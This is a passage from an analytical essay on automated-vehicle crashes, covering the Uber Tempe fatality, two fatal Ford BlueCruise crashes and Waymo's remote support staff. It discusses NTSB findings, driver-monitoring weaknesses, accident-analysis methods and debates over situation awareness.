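Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely saw people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this hazard with motorized dummies that stepped into the road, but it did not design its software to anticipate the hazard.

Each Uber test car had a camera facing the driver's seat, and between April 2017 and February 2018 the company used such videos to identify 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But supervisors rarely checked the videos unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. On the night of the crash, she looked toward the bottom of the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads.

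Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the operator to record unusual events. Uber then replaced that person with a simpler tablet that the operator could use alone, which allowed the company to run more cars. The change also removed a second person who could watch the road and might have noticed the operator's phone.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off as well. Uber and Volvo considered them incompatible with Uber's system because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its equipment on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organization,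 the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

By December 2018, Uber had solved both compatibility problems and resumed testing with Volvo's systems on. It had also brought back the second employee, installed a camera that warned operators who looked away, and updated the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. In a simulation of the crash with the newer software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a scene its engineers already knew, so the result is better evidence that they had fixed these faults than that the new system was safe in general.

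### Would an attentive operator have stopped?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. This is probably an underestimate, because investigators appear to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time before impact. A braking car takes longer to reach the same point than one that keeps its speed, so the operator would have had roughly another three-quarters of a second.

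The Tempe police also concluded that the crash was avoidable, but their figures are less convincing. They estimated, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, that Vasquez could have seen Herzberg from 143 feet away and stopped 43 feet short of her. At the car's speed, that would have left Vasquez only about half a second to react, even with maximum braking. In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Green criticizes the police analysis for misreading research on reaction times and for applying findings about ordinary drivers to people who supervise self-driving cars.

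Victor and colleagues' track experiment supports the second criticism, because some drivers watched the road and still hit an obstacle they expected the car to deal with. An operator who saw Herzberg might likewise have waited for the car to slow down. But Uber had trained Vasquez to expect mistakes, and a person in the road is a more obvious reason to brake than a garbage bag on a test track. So it seems likely that watching the road would have prevented the death.

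### Probable cause and prosecution

The NTSB identified the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little to counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that seldom fails. The NTSB traced all three to a poor safety culture.
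- Herzberg was impaired and crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transportation department did not oversee automated-vehicle testing sufficiently.

At the time of the crash, Uber's test division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing automated cars with someone inside. Federal regulators invited companies to submit safety assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require and evaluate these assessments, and that Arizona approve each company's plan for dealing with inattentive operators before allowing it to test.

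The operator faced criminal charges, but the company did not. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and in March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. That office had taken the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. In 2020, a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she had been listening to a television show on her phone, not watching it. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

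The two outcomes are compatible with the NTSB's findings, since the agency does not determine legal fault and a company can contribute to a death without committing a crime. Still, only the person in the driver's seat was convicted of a crime, which is why writers often cite the case as an example of a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human takes the blame for a wider system's failure.

### Information that did not reach the right agent

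A distributed account begins with the exchanges between agents instead of the operator's phone. In *Distributed Situation Awareness and Vehicle Automation* (2020), Salmon, Stanton and Walker use the Tempe crash to argue that designers should consider what both people and devices need to know, and what has to pass between them. The NTSB's evidence contains several exchanges that failed or never existed:

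| Information | Where it was | Where it was needed | Why it did not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzberg's successive positions | The car's sensor records | The software that predicted her path | The software disregarded earlier positions after each change of label |
| The car was holding back its brakes | The driving system | The operator | Uber's design provided no alert at that point |
| The operator was looking down | The camera facing her | A supervisor, or an alarm in the car | Nobody watched the video live, and the camera had no alarm |
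| People often crossed away from crosswalks | Operators and trainers | The software's model of pedestrians | Uber had not built this behavior into the model |

These failures developed over different lengths of time. The software lost Herzberg's track within seconds, while Uber had months to act on what its operators knew about pedestrians. An investigator who looked only at the last six seconds would find the first two failures and could easily miss the others.

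Telling Vasquez that the car was holding back its brakes would not have been useful, because it would have given her only 1.2 seconds, less than half the time she had needed to respond to the earlier alert. A live alarm linked to the camera could have interrupted her much sooner. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

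### AcciMap and seven other methods

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019), Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight accident analysis methods to the crash to find one that a proposed British road-collision investigation body could use.

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, a method that the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1990s. The analyst first draws up an Actor Map, which lists everyone with some responsibility for safety, arranged in levels from the equipment and the road up to government. For each actor, the analyst then records the decisions, actions and failures to act that influenced the crash, and draws arrows to show how one led to another. Stanton and colleagues used eight levels and identified 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events.

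| Method | What it describes | What it brought out at Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Contributions at each level and the links between them | Causes ranging from missing international standards to the operator's phone |
| STAMP-CAST | Controls that should have kept the system safe | Failures at every level, mainly of control rather than feedback |
| EAST with broken nodes | Tasks, agents and information that failed | 9 of 16 tasks, 5 of 19 agents and 8 of 26 items of information |
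| FRAM | Functions whose performance varied | 7 of 13 functions departed from what safe operation required |
| HFACS | Failures sorted into standard categories | Too many tasks for one operator, among other failures |
| Fault tree | Conditions that combined to cause the crash | Herzberg's crossing, the disabled Volvo brakes and the late intervention |
| Bow-tie | Threats, defenses and consequences | Six threats, with no defense that worked |
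| STEP | A timeline for each actor | The order of events, but not the management decisions behind them |

An analysis of the driver alone can show that Vasquez looked away, but the AcciMap also helps explain why her attention was the last defense. Uber had planned to test in California, where regulators required a permit and revoked its cars' registrations when it refused to get one. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state. Uber tested there without binding technical standards, assigned several tasks to one operator and disabled Volvo's safety systems. Each decision reduced the number of people or devices that could catch a mistake.

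The map also leads to a wider set of remedies than a driver-level analysis, which might suggest better training or a stricter phone ban. Stanton and colleagues proposed 21 changes, including new testing laws, a second operator with separate controls, a fence on the median and a requirement to put phones in the glove compartment. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon say the purpose is to move attention from the driver and pedestrian to the wider influences that were necessary for the collision.

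AcciMap's advantage over the NTSB's investigation is smaller. The NTSB also examined Uber's management, Arizona's rules and federal policy, without using the method. It had better evidence too, since Stanton and colleagues worked from the NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage. They write that the car tried to use the disabled Volvo brakes, but Uber's software was holding back its own braking. They also describe the road as unlit, although the police found five of the six nearby streetlights working, so their recommendation to improve the lighting rests partly on an error. An AcciMap can prompt investigators to ask about lighting, but they need other evidence to find out whether the lights were on.

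Stanton and colleagues' ranking of the methods is also less objective than it looks in their tables. AcciMap satisfied six of seven principles of accident causation, more than any other method, but those principles come from the work of Rasmussen, who also developed AcciMap. Stanton and colleagues rated the methods' practicality themselves and found little evidence about the reliability or validity of most of the methods. They ranked AcciMap above EAST, however, which Stanton helped to develop, so they were not simply favoring their own method. The comparison makes a reasonable case for AcciMap's breadth, but it does not show that two investigators would produce the same map, or that either map would identify the most important causes.

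### Where awareness resides

The Tempe logs provide an unusually concrete example for the dispute over whether a system can have situation awareness. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car had recorded an object that the operator had not seen. People who take the distributed view would count that record as awareness in part of the system, while those who think only individuals can be aware would say that nobody was yet aware of the object.

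Endsley defends the individual view in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015). She argues that awareness is a person's knowledge, while devices hold data that people may or may not turn into knowledge. A display can show a correct warning that its reader misses or misunderstands, so calling the warning "awareness" hides that failure. She also rejects the charge that her approach ignores teams. In her account, team members must share the information their jobs have in common, but not everything each of them knows.

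Stanton, Salmon and Walker reply in *Let the Reader Decide* (2015) that the whole system is the right unit of analysis, though they do not claim that a radar is conscious of what it detects. They argue that many tasks depend on information that no one person holds, so studying people separately misses the exchanges that make the work possible. Hutchins made the same argument about the cockpit.

The Tempe evidence favors Endsley on one important point. Her distinction between data and comprehension describes the failure better than the idea that the car was aware of the danger but did not alert the operator. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it had only positions and a series of wrong labels. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, no person or device at Uber had the most important information, that something was about to cross the car's path. If the car had passed on its interpretation,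 Vasquez would have been told about a vehicle in another lane.

The distributed view explains other parts of the crash better. The camera's record of Vasquez looking down was already useful and only needed to reach an alarm or a supervisor. Uber's operators knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, but the software did not account for this. Analyzing Vasquez's awareness would not directly reveal either gap, because neither concerned what she knew about the road.

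Each view also implies a way the crash could have been prevented. If the operator's awareness was decisive, an attentive operator should have been able to stop. The NTSB concluded that she probably could have. A working backup should also have prevented the death, even with Vasquez looking at her phone, if one agent can make up for another's lapse. Volvo's simulations suggest that it usually would have. Both implications are probably right, so the crash cannot establish which theory is true, but it can show what each leads an investigator to notice.

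Their recommendations differ mainly in emphasis. Under Endsley's approach, designers start with what the operator must perceive, understand and predict, and plan displays, training and workload around those needs. Researchers can test the result by pausing a simulation and asking the operator what is happening. The distributed approach would also cover links that bypass the operator, such as those from the sensor history to the prediction software and from the camera to a supervisor. An analyst can trace these links in logs and procedures, but can't conclude that anyone understood a message just because it arrived.

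Stanton, in *Drivers' Reactions to Automated Vehicles*, recommends that designers build a "chatty" co-pilot instead of a "silent" autopilot. The advice seems apt here, because Uber's system was silent until the last fifth of a second before the crash. But a car that announced every uncertain object would have talked almost constantly on city streets, and its operator might soon have stopped listening. Designers would need a rule for deciding which uncertainties the car should mention, and the concept of distributed awareness does not provide one.

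### Dekker's objection to "lost awareness"

Dekker, who treats human error as the start of an investigation, raises a different objection in *The Danger of Losing Situation Awareness* (2015). He argues that "loss of situation awareness" often describes only the gap between what a person knew at the time and what investigators know afterward. Presenting that gap as a cause treats hindsight as an explanation and can blame the person in technical language.

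Stanton and colleagues' own comparison shows how easily this happens. Their HFACS analysis lists "driver losing situation awareness" of the road as a perceptual error. The entry adds nothing to the plainer statement that Vasquez was looking down. It also places the loss in one person, a view that supporters of distributed awareness reject. HFACS has standard categories for unsafe acts by individuals, so the wording may reflect the method more than the analysts' beliefs.

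The NTSB's term "automation complacency" is open to a similar criticism. The agency partly explained the term by citing research that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails, but the label alone does not explain why Vasquez felt able to look away. The record suggests some reasons. She had completed the route 73 times with the automation on. About 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her a performance award a few months earlier. In terms of the perceptual cycle, her experience gave her little reason to expect that looking away would end badly.

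Salmon, Walker and Stanton responded to Dekker in *Broken Components Versus Broken Systems* (2015) by arguing that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. This view makes it harder to automatically blame one operator, but it does not fully answer Dekker's objection. "The system lost awareness" can be as empty as "the driver lost awareness" unless the analyst identifies which information was missing, who needed it and why it did not arrive. Attributing the loss to the system can also obscure individual duties. Vasquez had agreed to watch the road, and Uber's managers had chosen to rely on her without checking that she did. A description of the whole system should make both facts easier to see.

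Despite these disagreements, all three positions count against Uber's arrangement, in which one person supervised a usually reliable machine with little feedback and almost no oversight. Endsley warns, from her own research on automation, that people who only monitor a system tend to fall "out of the loop" and are slow to recognize when they must act. Stanton, Salmon and Walker would add backups and better exchanges between agents, and Dekker would ask which pressures and habits made the arrangement seem normal. All of them could support Uber's decision to restore a second employee after the crash, but for different reasons. Endsley could support it because it helps the operator stay aware, Stanton, Salmon and Walker because it compensates when she does not, and Dekker because it makes looking away less normal.

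## Two fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes in 2024

BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Its software tracks their gaze through a camera and sounds an alert if they look away for too long, unlike the camera in Tempe, which recorded Uber's operator looking down but could not alert anyone. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E electric SUVs in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at more than 70 miles per hour, and three people died. In both cases, the software classified the driver as attentive during the last five seconds before the crash, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

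### San Antonio and Philadelphia

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving his Ford home to Houston in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. The road was straight and lit, with little traffic. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane. Its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped. A woman in a Chevrolet reached the Honda first and narrowly avoided it by quickly changing lanes. She then saw the Ford hit the Honda, between 5 and 15 seconds later by her varying estimates. The Honda's driver died.

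The Chevrolet had not blocked the Ford driver's view. He could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds before impact, and at least some of its rear lights were probably on. He told police that he had been following directions to a charging station, and he said of the Honda, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The second crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers farther on. The Ford, with a 23-year-old woman in the driver's seat, then hit the Elantra, pushing it into the Prius and both cars into a passing Toyota Corolla. The crash killed two men, the Prius's driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver,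 who was getting out of his car.

In Philadelphia, a curve and a slight crest limited the view to about 524 feet. The Genesis may have limited it further, but investigators could not tell when the Genesis had moved out of the way because the Ford's BlueCruise computer saved only the last two seconds before the crash. They estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter; the legal limit is 0.08. A blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis.

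| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
| Time available to see the stopped car | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds at most |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds | 4 seconds on the center screen, 1 on the road | Toward the windshield, but probably on a phone |
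| Software's assessment of the driver | Attentive, with medium to high confidence | Attentive, with high confidence |
| Car's first record of the stopped car | No data | 0.4 seconds before impact |
| Braking or evasive steering | None by driver or car | None by driver or car |

### What the car could not do at highway speed

Two systems in the Mach-E could have braked for a stopped car: adaptive cruise control, which is part of BlueCruise, and automatic emergency braking, a separate system that acts only when a collision is close.

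Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 miles per hour. "Stationary" means that the car's sensors have never detected the vehicle moving. Ford did this to prevent false braking. The sensors can misidentify signs, overpasses and bridge supports as stopped vehicles, especially at the long distances that matter at high speed, and a car that brakes suddenly on a clear highway endangers the traffic behind it. Ford told the NTSB that it believed its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry.

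False braking is dangerous, and a false alarm can make a driver lose trust in a system, as one did in the Warwickshire study. But Ford's choice left drivers to deal with stationary vehicles at the speeds where they have the least time to react.

Emergency braking had no such cutoff, but it required strong evidence from the radar and camera together. The system gave each detection a confidence score from 0 to 5 and would brake only at 5. In Philadelphia, it recorded a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis, two seconds before impact. It then recorded no vehicle ahead until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it detected the Elantra with a confidence of 0. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if it sounded. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to react to a stationary car at night and at highway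 speed.

A driver could not have learned all of this from the owner's manual. In it, Ford told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times and warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system. Ford also warned that the car might not detect vehicles at night without tail lights. But it did not mention the 65-mile-per-hour cutoff, which was one of the main reasons to watch the road, and it described emergency braking for vehicles as working up to the car's top speed.

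Experience could have been just as misleading. Ford's definition of "stationary" excludes a car that the sensors have tracked as it slows to a stop, so the cruise control could still respond to a queue forming ahead. Below 65 miles per hour, it could also slow for a car that was already stopped when the sensors first detected it. An owner who had seen the car handle both situations many times might reasonably conclude that it would brake for stopped cars.

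The San Antonio driver had bought his Mach-E new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. The NTSB treated this as evidence that he knew the car and ruled out inexperience as a factor. But he could have driven those miles and come to trust the car more without ever encountering the cutoff. The agency also ruled out unfamiliarity as a factor in the Philadelphia crash, although it could not establish how much that driver had used BlueCruise.

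Safety ratings would not have warned buyers either. When Ford built these cars, the main American tests of emergency braking drove a car toward a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 miles per hour, and the European tests at no more than about 50. The Mach-E performed well in both. From September 2029, a new federal standard will require most new cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 miles per hour, day or night. Between 62 and about 90 miles per hour, the system must brake, but the standard does not specify by how much.

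Even late braking could save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 miles per hour would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 miles per hour if it started to brake 146 feet away, the distance it would need to stop from 62 miles per hour. According to a study the agency cites, lowering the impact speed from 74 to 39 miles per hour reduces the probability of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. The calculation is illustrative because the standard does not require a car traveling at 74 miles per hour to start braking that early.

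### How the car watched the driver

The Mach-E's driver monitoring system uses a camera on top of the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head. Its software assigns each glance to a zone, such as the windshield, the instruments, the center screen or the footwell. It counts only glances at the windshield as looking at the road.

A driver who looks away from the road for five seconds straight gets an alert, usually a chime and a message on the instrument display. If the driver is already looking at that display, the message comes first and the chime follows three seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car gives a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, and eventually slows to about 6 miles per hour or stops.

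The weakness is that a look at the road lasting only 0.2 seconds resets the five-second timer. A driver who glanced up that briefly after every five seconds could therefore spend about 96% of the time looking elsewhere without an alert.

The San Antonio driver came close to doing this. In the last five seconds, he looked at the center screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 and the road for 0.2. The timer restarted each time he looked up, and none of his glances at the screen exceeded the two-second maximum that federal guidelines recommend for in-car devices.

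Such short looks at the road are rarely enough to notice something unexpected. In one laboratory experiment that the NTSB cites, people watched brief clips of driving, and only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard. They missed 57% of the hazards, even though they were sudden and obvious. A driver on a quiet highway at night has similarly little reason to expect a stopped car.

In Philadelphia, the problem was the software's reading of the driver's gaze, which it recorded as directed at the windshield for the full five seconds. But the camera also saved one photograph, taken two seconds before impact, showing her holding a dark object with curved edges near the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb wrapped around it. Investigators thought it was probably a phone. Her phone records showed no call or text message at that moment, but they would not show app use, and investigators never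 obtained the phone.

Investigators tested whether the software could make this mistake by putting a driver in an identical parked car and matching his posture to the photograph. They asked him to look at a phone at the top of the wheel, with the phone first upright and then sideways. Both times, the software classified him as looking through the windshield, because the camera faces the driver and cannot detect an object between the wheel and the road. The test used only one driver in one parked car, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

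Other organizations already test for both weaknesses. Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, requires an alert after three seconds of looking away for its top ratings. It also requires one when shorter glances add up to ten seconds within any thirty, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The system must also detect a phone near the top of the steering wheel. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

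These rules would probably have produced an alert in Philadelphia, but their effect in San Antonio is harder to judge. The NTSB says the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact. That seems too high, because the first of his two long glances led to an alert 29 seconds before impact, so most of that glance came before the 30-second period. The recorded glances add up to at least 10 seconds, the European limit. He may also have reset the count by looking at the road for two seconds after his second alert. The three-second rule would have interrupted his long glances sooner, but none of his last three glances at the screen lasted three seconds.

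The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by insurers, has tested these systems since 2024. Its tests check how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can fool it. IIHS and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favorably compared with its competitors. A buyer who chose one of the better-rated systems could therefore still have had the monitoring that failed in these crashes.

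### Two mistaken pictures

Both drivers behaved as if the car would deal with whatever was ahead, while the car's software wrongly classified them as watching the road. These errors reinforced each other, because the software gave no alert when it classified a driver as attentive, and without an alert the driver had no sign that anything was wrong.

One agent can make up for another's lapse only if it detects the lapse. Ford's camera improved on the hands-only check in the Williston Tesla, but it measured where a driver was looking rather than what the driver had understood. Victor and colleagues' track experiment suggests that even a perfect gaze tracker would fail to flag a driver who sees a hazard but expects the car to deal with it.

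Drivers also lacked information about the car. The instrument display showed that hands-free mode was on, but not that the cruise control would not respond to a car that had already stopped when they were driving above 65 miles per hour. Ford could have displayed this whenever the car exceeded that speed, although drivers might soon have stopped noticing a message that appeared on almost every highway trip.

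The evidence that the drivers were distracted is stronger than the evidence that they relied too much on the automation. The NTSB never interviewed either of them. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention, then declined an NTSB interview through his lawyer. Investigators inferred his overreliance from his glances, the two earlier alerts and his experience with the car. But people also look at navigation screens when they drive manually, and nobody knows how this driver behaved when he did.

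The inference is weaker still in Philadelphia, because a drunk driver using a phone at 72 miles per hour in a work zone would be dangerous in any car. The NTSB interprets the position of her phone as a way to avoid alerts, but she may just have held it where it was easy to see. Several studies have found that drivers do more things unrelated to driving with partial automation than without it. This makes overreliance plausible in both crashes, but how much it contributed in Philadelphia remains uncertain.

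### What reached Ford and the regulator

Carmakers and regulators can correct a system's weaknesses only if they hear about its crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks after it happened, when its staff read the driver's post on an online forum for Mach-E owners. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, from NTSB investigators. The investigators had heard about it two days earlier from a state police officer who asked whether they had experience with BlueCruise.

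Both cars could send data to Ford wirelessly, but no single stream showed both that a car had crashed and whether BlueCruise was on. One program transmitted whether BlueCruise was on but not whether the airbags had deployed. Another covered Ford's automatic emergency-call feature, which is off by default and apparently made no call in San Antonio. In Philadelphia, it started a call two seconds after the crash and took about seven minutes to complete it. Investigators could not confirm that the city's emergency services received the call, and Ford suggested that it might have gone to a center across the river in New Jersey. The feature also sent Ford data about the crash, but not whether BlueCruise was on, so the company apparently had a record of the crash that gave it no reason to suspect its automation.

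The cars' records were also incomplete. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise computer saved nothing. Ford suggested that it had lost power, although the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived. In Philadelphia, the car's BlueCruise computer saved two seconds of data from before the impact, along with images of only 160 by 120 pixels. Investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool from a supplier to read the gaze data. Without this help, neither they nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

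Federal rules require crash recorders to save basic information such as speed and braking. In December 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) extended the required recording time from 5 seconds to 20 but did not require data on automation. The NTSB had asked for such data in 2017, after the Williston crash. NHTSA later planned to consider requiring it, then dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union already requires recorders to save the status of safety systems, which in practice covers much of what partial automation does.

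These gaps affect the national crash statistics because carmakers can report only the crashes they know about. Since 2021, NHTSA has required them to report a crash if partial automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash involved a death, a trip to the hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle.

From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. No other carmaker submitted more than 99, and Ford submitted 35. Tesla's cars automatically sent the information behind 83% of its reports. The NTSB's percentages imply that this was true of about a quarter of the reports from all other companies combined. Partial automation is also common in other makes. Among 2023 models from nine large carmakers, not including Tesla, 54% had lane centering, which combines with adaptive cruise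 control to make a Level 2 system.

Tesla's large share therefore reflects how it learns of crashes more than how often its cars have them. Differences in the systems and in how people use them could also contribute, so the share does not show that Tesla's system is as safe as the others. To compare crash rates, researchers would need to know how many miles people drove with each system on, but carmakers do not have to report this.

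### Causes, recommendations and Ford's response

The NTSB identified these probable causes and contributing factors:

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver did not respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation screen, that stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise | The driver did not respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone, that stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it |
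| Contributing factors | The car could not detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda was in a traffic lane, possibly because its driver was drunk | The driver was about 27 mph over the limit; Ford had not properly combined its speed-limiting system with BlueCruise |

The agency's official causes leave out much of what its investigation found about the cars. It found that the monitoring system did not effectively counter distraction, but it does not list the system as a cause of either crash. The cars failed to respond in both San Antonio and Philadelphia, yet the agency lists this as a contributing factor only in San Antonio.

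The speed-limiting system in the Philadelphia finding is cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. Drivers can use BlueCruise without it, or set it to allow up to 20 miles per hour over the limit. The car did not record whether the system was on. Investigators inferred that it was off because the car was going 72 miles per hour, and the system would have allowed only 65 in a 45 zone. This assumes the camera had read the work-zone signs. The car's map still listed the old limit of 55, and with that limit the system would have allowed 75. Either way, Ford's design let the car drive itself through a work zone far above the limit.

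The NTSB made six new recommendations:

- **The US Department of Transportation** should issue guidelines for partial automation, covering maximum speeds, driver engagement and which safety systems must be on.
- **NHTSA** should require cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturers of serious crashes, record data about the automation, and have monitoring that detects repeated short glances and phones in the line of sight.
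- **Ford** should improve its monitoring in the same ways, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set stricter speed tolerances.

The two recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles, so they would not change cars like the two in these crashes. The agency also repeated its call for technology that prevents drunk people from driving. Congress had told regulators to issue a rule on this by November 2024, but they missed the deadline. Such technology might have kept the Ford in Philadelphia and the Honda in San Antonio off the road.

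Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". In a statement published by ArcaMax, it also said that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that alcohol was a key factor "in these incidents". That wording could mislead about San Antonio, where the drunk driver was in the stationary Honda. Police evaluated the Ford's driver at the scene and found no signs of intoxication. In Shepardson's report, Ford is more precise, noting that a Mach-E driver was drunk in one of the two crashes. Ford's point about defects also doesn't answer the NTSB's main criticism, which was about how Ford had designed the system.

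CBT News reported that the board concluded the crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise, but this is not among the 20 findings in the final report. Even if true, it would not excuse Ford's driver monitoring, since an update could keep the same rules for judging attention.

The NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations to Ford and the two federal bodies on April 14, 2026, and asked for replies within 90 days, but it cannot force any of them to act. NHTSA, which can order recalls, had moved its own investigation of BlueCruise to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, in January 2025, according to CBT News.

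### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

Two crashes cannot show whether partial automation makes driving safer or more dangerous overall, since nobody counts the collisions it prevents. In a 2024 study, IIHS compared the crash rates of cars with partial automation and the same or similar models with only crash avoidance features, such as emergency braking. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality, IIHS found no lower crash rate among the cars with partial automation and concluded that the technology is mainly a convenience.

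By contrast, the evidence for emergency braking is strong. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cited an earlier IIHS study in which cars with both collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 50% fewer rear-end crashes. So when a carmaker credits its whole driver-assistance package with preventing crashes, the benefit may come from the braking rather than the automated steering.

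The IIHS study covered two makes and systems that are now about a decade old, none of them BlueCruise. It compared cars by their equipment, so it could have missed a real benefit or harm if owners rarely switched the automation on. Finding no reduction counts against claims that partial automation had already made these cars safer, but it does not establish that the automation made them more dangerous.

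Later research cited by the NTSB concerns drivers' behavior rather than crash rates. In a 2025 study, drivers did considerably more unrelated activities with newer systems, which steered for longer without interruption, than with older ones from the same manufacturer. Better steering could therefore prevent some crashes but make drivers less ready to prevent others. In another 2025 study, by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel received a first warning about every 3.2 miles on average. Homendy said these drivers learned the sequence of warnings and found time for other activities between them.

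On the other hand, drivers appear to stay more engaged when they share the steering with a system that holds the center of the lane less precisely, perhaps because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. This works only if they keep their hands on the wheel, which hands-free systems are meant to make unnecessary. Homendy often uses adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but leaves lane centering off because, she said, "I will get distracted."

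## Waymo's driverless cars, their remote staff and the road authorities

Drivers do more than steer and brake. They work out which lane a crooked row of cones is closing, call an ambulance after a crash, and move the car when a police officer wants the street clear. Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, had 4,488 driverless cars in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). These cars operate at Level 4 and do all the driving themselves, but the rest of the driver's job has passed to remote staff, roadside crews and sometimes people who never agreed to do it.

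### Where the driver's work went

| Part of a taxi driver's job | Who does it at Waymo |
|---|---|
| Steering, braking and avoiding collisions | The car |
| Making sense of an unusual scene | The car, sometimes with an answer from remote staff |
| Calling for help after a crash | Remote staff |
| Dealing with the police | Remote staff with special training |
| Moving a car that is stuck | A roadside crew, or a police officer at the scene |
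| Finding out about planned road closures | Waymo's operations staff, and the car when it gets there |

In January 2026, a Waymo car braking from 17 miles per hour hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. The child reported minor injuries. A driver in the car would also have called 911, and could have got out to help.

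Some of the work falls to the public services. During a shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer had to move a Waymo car himself. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he took about 30 seconds to get into the front seat. He then spent nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, switching off the automation and driving the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes. That is quick for someone who doesn't know the car, but an officer at a shooting has more urgent things to do, and he could have directed a human taxi driver to move with a hand signal.

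### What remote staff see and may tell the car

A remote assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D view of what the car has detected, and can rewind the feeds to see how the problem arose. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the exchange as mainly questions and answers. For example, a car that reaches an odd arrangement of cones might send a question about which lane they close. The assistant can answer, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

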